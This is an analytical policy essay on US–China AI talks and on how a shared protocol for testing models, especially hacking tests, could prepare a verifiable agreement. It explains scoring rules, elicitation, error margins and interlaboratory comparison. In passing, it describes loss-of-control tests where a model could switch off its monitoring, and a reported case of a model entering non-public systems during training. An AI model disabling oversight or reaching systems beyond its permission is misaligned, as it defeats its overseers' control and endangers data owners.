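# Shared AI testing methods as groundwork for verifiable US–China agreements

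## AI testing and the US–China talks

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, are in the United States and China. The two governments have met occasionally since 2024 to discuss AI's dangers. In November 2026, the American side said it expected the two countries to compare how they test new models before release. Comparing test methods could help prepare for a later agreement that limits advanced AI and lets each government check that the other is complying, though the comparison itself would not impose any limits.

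### How governments test an AI model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, ending in a score or a judgement. In a simple hacking evaluation, testers might prepare 40 small computer systems, build a security flaw into each, and hide a secret line of text behind the flaw. They give the model ordinary hacking tools, and it passes a task if it produces the secret text within an hour. Because a model can respond differently to the same request, the testers let it try each task five times. If it succeeds in 90 of its 200 attempts, its pass rate is 45%.

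Even in a test this simple, the score depends partly on how the test is run and scored. Suppose the 90 successes fall on 28 of the 40 tasks. A tester who counts a task as solved when any one of the five attempts works will report 70% instead of 45% from the same results. A longer time limit or better tools might raise both figures. The test protocol is the set of written rules that specify the tasks, tools, time and computing budget, number of attempts, scoring and reporting. Without knowing the protocol, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 70% in one country is more capable than a model that scores 45% in another.

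Governments have taken an interest in hacking tests because a model that can find and exploit software flaws gives a scarce skill to anyone able to run it, including criminal gangs as well as states. These tests also resemble real hacking fairly closely. With biological weapons, the worry is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. This is harder to test because nobody can let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it succeeds, so testers use stand-ins. They may ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or give beginners a harmless planning exercise, half of them with the model's help and half without, and compare the results.

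Tests for loss of control check what a model does when it could act against the instructions or interests of the people running it. Testers might put a model in a simulated office, set it a goal, leave the monitoring software where the model could switch it off, and record what happens. Real incidents have made the subject somewhat more urgent. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

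The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

### Verification, trust and good practice

Verification is the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. It works almost as a substitute for trust, because it gives a government reasons for confidence that do not rest on the other side's word. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile launchers partly because each could count the other's launchers from its own satellites. Verification seldom removes all doubt, so governments look for adequate verification, which leaves no more doubt than they are willing to accept. How much doubt to accept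 is a political judgement informed by technical facts.

Exchanging good practice falls well short of this. Suppose CAISI gave its Chinese counterpart the full protocol for the hacking test above and received a Chinese one in return. Each side would know how the other tests, but not which models the other had tested, how those models scored, or whether a reported score came from the model that a company went on to release. Neither side would have made a commitment for the other to verify, because a test protocol doesn't limit what either side can do.

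If the two governments went further and agreed that no company may release a model that passes more than half of the hacking tasks unless it has certain safeguards, somebody would have to verify that companies complied. A common protocol would help by defining what "more than half" means, but it would not show that a company had tested the right model or reported the result honestly. The official talks have so far not come close to such an agreement.

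### Geneva and the two-year gap

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The talks took place while the United States was trying to keep the most advanced chips out of China. They produced no joint statement and no date for a second round.

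Later in 2024 the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits this agreement to the Geneva dialogue. The agreement stated a principle but included no procedure for checking whether either side observed it. The two governments then did not formally discuss AI risks until 2026.

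### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. By "protocols" he seems to have meant agreed rules in general, not testing in particular.

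Chinese scholars did discuss testing that same week. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed focusing on narrow areas of shared risk, including technical exchanges on AI safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanging evaluation methods, on the condition that China not have to accept a passive role in assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. Neither scholar speaks for the government, but both supported comparing test methods six months before an American cabinet member put it on the expected agenda.

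Bessent thought the talks might begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen.

### The September session and the White House summit

The new dialogue opened in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's same-day report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about economic and trade matters, with a single sentence on AI at the end. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism.

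Most of what is known about the officials' discussions comes from Bessent. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed to create a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報). He hoped the two governments could agree on the main risks, and he named runaway AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. Bessent had in mind a recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and he blamed OpenAI's management for it. He expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

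Xi's state visit to the United States began that Wednesday, and the leaders had approved the plan by the time it ended on Friday 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments' announcements, which match almost clause for clause. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but neither mentions testing. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

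The incident channel drew most of the attention, and some observers likened it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could help a government explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but it depends on voluntary notice and so would not reveal an incident that a government prefers to hide. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but noted that analysts saw value in the working groups it created.

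### Testing reaches the agenda

Through October and early November, Chinese officials spoke about AI in broad terms or not at all. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Those standards could cover testing, but Wang did not elaborate. He, Bessent and Greer held a video call on 6 November. The official Chinese summary, 新华社's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covered economic and trade matters, including Chinese complaints about new American restrictions, but did not mention AI.

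Bessent gave the clearest statement on testing in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they also expected to exchange best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

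"Best practices" can include advice that each side is free to ignore, and the phrase does not commit either side to a common test. A Chinese-language report of the speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), used 规范 (*guifan*), which is closer to "norms" or "specifications" and sounds somewhat firmer, though that may only be a translator's choice. Neither government has explained which meaning it intends.

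On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more reserved about the talks. He told reporters that each side had heard the other's perspective in technical-level conversations but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release checks among the topics. So only one government has publicly described the plan to exchange testing methods.

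### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the two-day annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account doesn't mention testing or a session of the AI dialogue. While in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

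Bessent gave the American account of the meeting on 20 November, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention the testing exchange he had predicted ten days earlier. The Chinese account includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement on military decisions. On the Monday of the same week, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

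It is uncertain whether the session promised for November took place. As late as 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri described it only as scheduled for that month, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on what the dialogue should take up next. Abiri argued that incident alerts are useful only once something has gone wrong, so the governments should turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, a proposal close to Bessent's item. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had happened or that officials had discussed testing anywhere else. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, since Bessent was there and the September session had also been held as part of other business. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

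Testing is therefore on the agenda only in the sense that one side has said it expects an exchange, and no public evidence shows that the exchange has begun. If it does begin, the governments will have to decide how ambitious to make it. That choice depends on whether agreeing now on what to measure in advanced AI models, how to measure it and how to report it would make a later agreement with verifiable limits more feasible. The following sections examine that question.

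## The argument for agreeing on measurement first

Neither government has published a draft of an agreement that would limit advanced AI, so an invented clause will have to stand in for one:

> Neither country shall allow the public release of a model's weights if the model scores above the agreed level on the agreed cyberattack test, unless the agreed safeguards are in place.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't withdraw those copies. The clause is a capability threshold, a limit defined by what a model can do. It would probably bind Chinese companies more often than American ones. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes downloadable models as a centrepiece of China's AI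 strategy, while the leading American companies keep their weights private. In a real negotiation, China would presumably want something in return.

### What the parties would have to settle

Suppose the agreed level is 60%. The imaginary model from the earlier hacking test scores 45% or 70%, depending on how testers count its attempts. Releasing its weights would therefore comply with the agreement under one scoring rule and break it under the other.

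Before anyone could say that a country had broken the clause, the parties would have to settle at least these points:

- which hacking tasks the test contains, how to keep developers from training a model on them, and when to replace them
- which tools, how much time and computing, and how many attempts the model gets, and how testers turn the attempts into a score
- how hard testers must work at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training (people who download the weights can do all of this)
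- how much error to allow for, if a model scores 58% on Monday and 62% on Thursday
- whether a company must repeat the test after making small changes to the model
- who runs the test, and how much of it the other country sees
- whether "public release" includes theft, or a release to several thousand registered customers
- which safeguards are enough, given that people who hold the weights may be able to remove them
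- what happens if a model passes as safe, and better tools push its score over the limit a year after release
- who decides a disputed case, and whether an honest mistake counts as a breach

A shared testing method could settle which tasks to use, under what conditions to run them, how to elicit a model's capabilities, and how much error to allow for. It would not determine which safeguards are enough or who decides disputes.

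### Six premises

The argument for doing the technical part of this work now has six premises:

1. A future agreement will contain a term that somebody has to measure.
2. Unsettled disputes over measurement can block an agreement or undo it.
3. Experts can reach technical agreement before governments reach political agreement, and the technical agreement lasts until governments need it.
4. AI tests can give both countries nearly the same answer.
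5. Joint work costs each side less than it gains.
6. Governments will use the result in time.

If the US and China agree now on what to measure, how to measure it and how to report it, a later agreement with verifiable limits becomes more feasible.

The invented clause contains a term that somebody has to measure, but not every agreement would. The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons had none. Other agreements might measure something other than a test score. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement that would forbid any training run above a certain size unless the country declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. Such a limit is a compute threshold, which is set by the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Computation here is a proxy, a quantity that governments limit in place of the thing that matters because they can observe it.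 The parties would still have to agree on how to add up the computation in a training run spread over several sites, and hacking scores wouldn't help with that. Scores might show when more efficient training had made the limit obsolete, but they would matter less than in the invented clause.

The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s partly support the premise about measurement disputes. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests. However, each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, and, as Daley points out, neither derived its number from seismology. Better instruments would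 have reduced the doubt, but the two governments might still have disagreed about whether the remaining doubt was acceptable.

Definitions in AI are already in dispute. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, demanded that all participants in the talks jointly draw the line between genuine security threats and technological competition. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account also accused the United States of trying to make its safety boundaries the default for everyone. If American officials alone had chosen the cyberattack test, a Chinese negotiator could make the same accusation about the invented clause. Developing the test together would at least weaken that objection.

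The premise about timing is that technical work can come first and that the resulting agreement will last. As a precedent for the first claim, Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty. Technical agreement on AI is less certain to last. Once nearly every new model can solve a set of hacking tasks, the set no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. Rules for writing new tasks and reporting results may stay useful longer than the tasks themselves. Daley thinks a twenty-year effort would be too slow for AI and recommends short cycles of work that the participants can revise.

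A small piece of evidence suggests that American and Chinese tests can agree. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the results were similar to what his company had found. This is encouraging, but the invented clause would require two laboratories to give nearly the same score to the same model. An interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing by the same protocol, would show how far their results differ. If the two countries' laboratories often differed by 15 points, a limit of 60% would be open to dispute for any model that one of them scored between 45% and 75%.

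Each government must judge that the benefits to itself outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk of revealing secrets or helping a rival build stronger models. A comparison that taught Chinese testers a great deal and American testers nothing would fail this condition, even if it made the world as a whole safer.

The remaining premise is that governments will use the result in time, which is unusually difficult for a limit on releasing weights. A ban can't remove models with strong hacking skills from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Someone in each government must also bring the technical work into a negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a parallel problem with a different structure.

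### Necessary, helpful or merely useful

"More feasible" in the conclusion could mean that shared methods are necessary for a verifiable agreement, that they make one quicker to reach or more likely, or only that they are useful in themselves. These claims differ considerably in strength and depend on different premises.

The claim that shared methods are necessary requires stronger versions of the premises about a measured term and about measurement disputes (1 and 2). The agreement would have to measure an AI test score, and an unsettled dispute over that score would always have to make the agreement fail. This is plausible for the invented clause, since the parties can't say what it forbids without a common scoring rule. It is much less plausible for verifiable agreements in general, because governments could limit computation instead. Someone could also accept that shared methods are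 necessary but see no reason to begin in 2026, because negotiators could write the test protocol during the treaty talks and attach it as an annex.

The claim that early work makes an agreement quicker or likelier depends on all six premises. If the methods go out of date, the negotiators have to start again. If the two countries' scores differ and nobody can explain why, opponents of an agreement might even gain new arguments. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the six were independent, the chance that all were true would be only about 26%. The premises are not independent, since a government that gains from joint work is also more likely to use it, so the real figure should be somewhat higher. Partial success may also be worth having. Even so, modest doubts about each premise add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

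Showing that early technical work speeds up agreements also requires knowing how the negotiations would have gone without it. The historical evidence on this is only indirect, because each treaty was negotiated under a single set of circumstances.

Joint work is useful in itself as long as its benefits to each side outweigh its drawbacks (premise 5), not counting any benefits from the hoped-for treaty. Suppose Chinese testers get a much higher hacking score from a model than American testers get from the same model, because the Chinese testers let it write a plan before it acts. The American testers can improve their own test the same week, whether or not any agreement follows. A large difference between the two countries' scores would also be useful, because it might expose a fault in one of the tests.

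### Regulation, recognition and hotlines

Agreeing on how to measure is a smaller step than harmonising regulation, which would require both countries to impose the same duties on their companies. With a common hacking test, China could still require official approval for any model that scores above 60%, while the United States left the decision to the company. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose a limited exchange of this kind in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, they want the two countries to share best practices in testing without binding commitments or synchronised policies. They would also keep arguments over open-source AI and export controls out of the technical talks. That would probably make the talks easier to hold, but it would postpone the question covered by the invented clause, whether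 companies may publish their weights.

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's test results in place of its own. An American regulator, for example, would treat a Chinese laboratory's score as if CAISI had produced it. This requires trusting the other country's testers as well as the method. A shared protocol reduces the trust needed, because a country that doubts a score can repeat the test if it has access to the model. Published weights would give it that access, but too late to prevent the release.

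A crisis hotline, by contrast, lets officials talk once something has gone wrong. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 collision of two aircraft near Hainan. Testers can compare methods in calm periods, without relying on anyone to answer a call when tempers are high. But both hotlines and shared tests require officials on the two sides to use terms such as "serious incident" in roughly the same sense.

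### Who argues for it

Most people who favour comparing tests do not claim that it would lead to a verifiable agreement. The clearest exception is Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, who wants joint testing to create a shared technical baseline "before treaty positions harden". But he wants to test the systems that would monitor an agreement. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would find out what a proposed system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The exercises could begin unofficially, or in each country separately. His argument supports doing technical work before political bargaining, but he does not extend it to hacking scores.

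Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the risks of four kinds of joint work in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether each could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, and rated these risks using their own judgement.

| Area of joint work | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunity for harm |
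|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification methods and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they did not advise against working together on evaluations. Their "protocols" include incident-reporting standards, companies' safety frameworks and other written procedures. An exchange of testing practices could therefore count as work on either protocols or evaluations. It resembles protocol work if officials write down methods that both countries already know, but it belongs with evaluations, and carries more risk,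 if they run tests together or share elicitation techniques.

Evaluations have a moderate rating because tests for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons draw on specialist knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this problem by working on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Those tests would be safer to share, but a security agreement probably would not use them, and they would do less to prepare for a limit on hacking ability. Practice on them could still show whether the two countries' laboratories can reproduce each other's scores.

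Bucknall and colleagues connect joint research on verification with later agreements. They expect trusted agreements to depend on both sides being able to check every layer of the technology and procedures involved, and they think developing verification methods jointly could make those methods more credible. Their verification category includes ways for an outsider to confirm that a reported audit result is accurate. They name a more modest benefit for evaluations, that countries could interpret and build on each other's results. The case for joint work assumes that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but their ratings cover only the drawbacks because they chose not to investigate benefits in detail.

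Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who co-wrote that paper, comes closest to the plan that Bessent later described. In May 2026 he urged the two governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks, and compared such tests to crash tests for cars. In his view, they could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. They should not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. Singer rejects any trade of advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He calls US–China talks a foundation for worldwide measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories. He argues that the exchange is useful in itself, and does not claim that shared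 tests would help verify a later limit.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum whose first listed task is to agree on how to define and classify AI risks and incidents. The forum would also exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the proposal in September 2026. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an existing arrangement between the two countries' armed forces. They want it to manage incidents and keep relations stable, and they do not present the definitions as preparation for verification.

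Some dialogues may not be able to agree even on definitions. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University compared the definitions that each government had published for six military terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to write common ones. Comparing definitions helps each side understand what the other means, but the invented clause could not work with two different definitions of the score.

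The Center for American Progress links definitions to later restraint more directly than Godek and Elmgren do. It wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow AI development. It also proposes a working group to explore "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, an idea it attributes to the Chinese side. None of its five recommendations deals with how either country would check that the other had slowed down.

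In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted a common understanding of the risks rather than negotiated outcomes. They mention American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques as a precedent for exchanging red-team methods. The comparison suggests that shared methods could lead to treaties, but they do not argue that this would happen with AI. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also supports joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing as one of several practical forms of cooperation.

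The American government has not described the exchange as a step towards a treaty either. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

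## What a shared testing method would consist of

The invented clause depends on a score on "the agreed cyberattack test". To have such a test, the parties would need to agree on several separate things, from what basic terms mean to what records testers keep. They could settle some of these quickly and still disagree widely on others.

Some governments have already begun this work together, without China. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and announced its present name in December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). In July 2026 it completed its first common guide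 for outside testers, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide covers tests that software or another AI model can score. Many of its practices also apply to tests of agents, but it leaves those tests out, so the members have not yet written common guidance for the kind of hacking test in the clause.

### Vocabulary

Even close allies use different words for the same things. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that other testers call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. If a Chinese official reports that a model passed its evaluation, an American reader may not know whether it passed one set of tasks or the whole exercise. The network also uses "capability elicitation" for what is called "performance optimisation" in guidance from the US National Institute of Standards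 and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has made the most direct attempt at a common American and Chinese vocabulary. Its experts published a glossary of AI terms in national security in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes the glossary as giving an American and a Chinese definition for each term. Li considers its definitions of "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" more precise than those either government uses.

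A test protocol needs a single definition for each term, including ordinary ones such as "attempt". If a model crashes after two minutes and the testers restart it, they must know whether that counts as one attempt or two. Li also points out that there is no process for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's work on standards, and proposes that each country's standards body, NIST in the US and the TC260 committee in China, appoint a liaison to the dialogue.

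### The threat and the tasks that stand for it

"Hacking ability" is too broad to test. One government might worry about a petty criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals through flaws that experts already know. Another might worry about an agent that finds unknown flaws in power grid software without human help. A test of how well a model guides a novice would not measure whether it can find new flaws by itself. To agree on what to test, the two governments would write a paragraph naming the attacker, the target and what the model contributes. Without it, they could each build a sound test, get different results, and waste months adjusting the scoring.

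National law can also change what a task measures. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Canadian graders had to judge whether models would help users infringe copyright. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user was no longer an offence there. The United States and China would probably find it easier to agree on cyberattack tasks than on copyright tasks, since both treat breaking into a hospital's computers as a crime.

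Once the parties agree on the threat, they need tasks that represent it, and the choice of tasks can matter more than anything else in the protocol. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on two published sets of hacking tasks. One model succeeded in about 67% of its attempts on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench, the harder set. With a limit of 60%, the invented clause would restrict this model only if the parties had chosen Intercode.

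Tasks also contain mistakes. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file the model had to use, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Each country would want to inspect the tasks for such mistakes before accepting a score.

Letting both countries inspect the test tasks conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. A developer that has seen the tasks can train a model on them, which usually raises its score, or train it to fail them if the developer wants to stay under a limit. Testers therefore keep some tasks private. The two governments could each write half of the private tasks, or ask a third country such as Singapore to hold them all. Either government could also publish a digital fingerprint of its tasks, a short code computed from the files, to prove later that it had not changed them. None of these arrangements lets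 a country check the other's tasks for faults before the test.

Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous material, including datasets on cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States and China could follow the same rule by sharing their method for writing test tasks, along with a few examples that are harmless or no longer in use.

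### Elicitation rules

Testers can treat two models equally by giving both the same instructions, tools and computing budget, or by giving each whatever brings out its best performance. NAAIMES recommends marking all answers by the same criteria, but says that how far to standardise the conditions under which models produce them should depend on the test's purpose. If the test supports a limit on releasing weights, testers need to try hard to bring out the model's best performance, because people who download the model will do the same.

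"Best" then depends on the testers' skill and patience, so the protocol would have to cap their effort. It might allow two engineers ten working days to prepare, and set a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers must also prepare on different tasks from those used for the final score, or they will tune the model to the test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and holding back 20–30% for the score. In the imaginary test of 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 would then count toward the score. A serious joint test would need several hundred tasks, or a separate set of practice tasks.

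The parties would also have to decide whether to remove the model's safeguards before testing. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test because it refuses most requests, but 65% once testers undo its training to refuse. The lower score describes what a casual user would get, and the higher one what a determined group could get from downloaded weights. The higher score is the one that matters for the invented clause. Testers can often remove the safeguards from open weights themselves, but they would probably need the developer's help with a private model.

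### Scores, baselines and margins

The earlier example of a model that scores either 45% or 70%, depending on how testers count its attempts, is realistic. When Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model passed some attempts and failed others on 45 tasks, and the other did so on 39. For about half the tasks, the result therefore depended on whether testers averaged the attempts or counted a single success as a pass.

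A shared method would also include human baselines, which show whether a score of 60% is the level of a student or a professional. The two countries' baselines are comparable only if both recruit similar people and test them under similar conditions. Suppose American testers recruit professional security consultants, who solve 70% of the tasks, and Chinese testers recruit students, who solve 40%. A model that scores 55% would be "below human level" in the American report and "above human level" in the Chinese one.

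The margin of error also depends on whether testers want to measure performance on the chosen tasks alone or on all similar tasks. In the earlier example, the model scored 45%, with 90 successes in 200 attempts. Suppose it fails 12 of the 40 tasks every time and solves 8 every time, while the other 20 are split evenly among one, two, three and four successes in five attempts. Testers who want to know how much the score would vary if they ran the same 40 tasks again would report a margin of about 5 points either way, at the usual 95% level. If they treat the 40 tasks as a sample of all similar tasks, they must also account for chance in which tasks were selected. The success rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the standard error is 0.39/√40, or about 0.06, and the margin is about 12 points.

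Both ways of calculating the margin of error are legitimate, but they measure different things. If one country reports "45% ± 5" and the other "45% ± 12", they may appear to disagree about the quality of the test when they have only used different definitions of error. A protocol could require each country to report both margins.

### Records

Good records let testers find out why two scores differ. NAAIMES recommends keeping the full log of what the model received, wrote and did, together with the model's version, the company or computer that ran it, the exact version of the test software and every setting. It also describes writing down and approving the plan before testing begins, which makes it harder to choose a scoring rule afterwards that makes the results look better.

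A complete log of a hacking test may contain a working attack. Each country could therefore keep its full logs at home and exchange only settings, scores and error messages. When the scores differ, a few named experts could read selected logs together. This would be slower than open exchange, and a country could still withhold an important log.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and a common object

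Measurement scientists distinguish two kinds of consistency. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeatedly measures the same thing by the same method within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, measure that thing.

Suppose CAISI tests a model three times and gets 57%, 59% and 58%, while a Chinese laboratory tests the same model and gets 66%, 65% and 67%. Together they have poor reproducibility, even though each laboratory has good repeatability and could not tell from its own results that anything was wrong. Under a 60% limit, they would reach opposite conclusions every time.

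To find such a gap, the laboratories need a reference object that all of them measure. Chemists who compare blood tests for lead, for example, send every laboratory a portion of the same well-mixed sample, so that differences in the results must come from the laboratories. This is an interlaboratory comparison. A common way to judge the result is to divide the difference between two laboratories' values by their combined margin of error:

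E = |x − y| / √(U² + V²)

Here x and y are the two values, and U and V are their 95% margins. If E is greater than 1, the laboratories normally look for a cause. In the example above, margins of 3 points each would give E = 8/√18, or about 1.9.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The network's first exercise came closest to a true interlaboratory comparison. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta, using public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on two of the sets:

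| Laboratory | School arithmetic | Reading comprehension | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result 89.9%) | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

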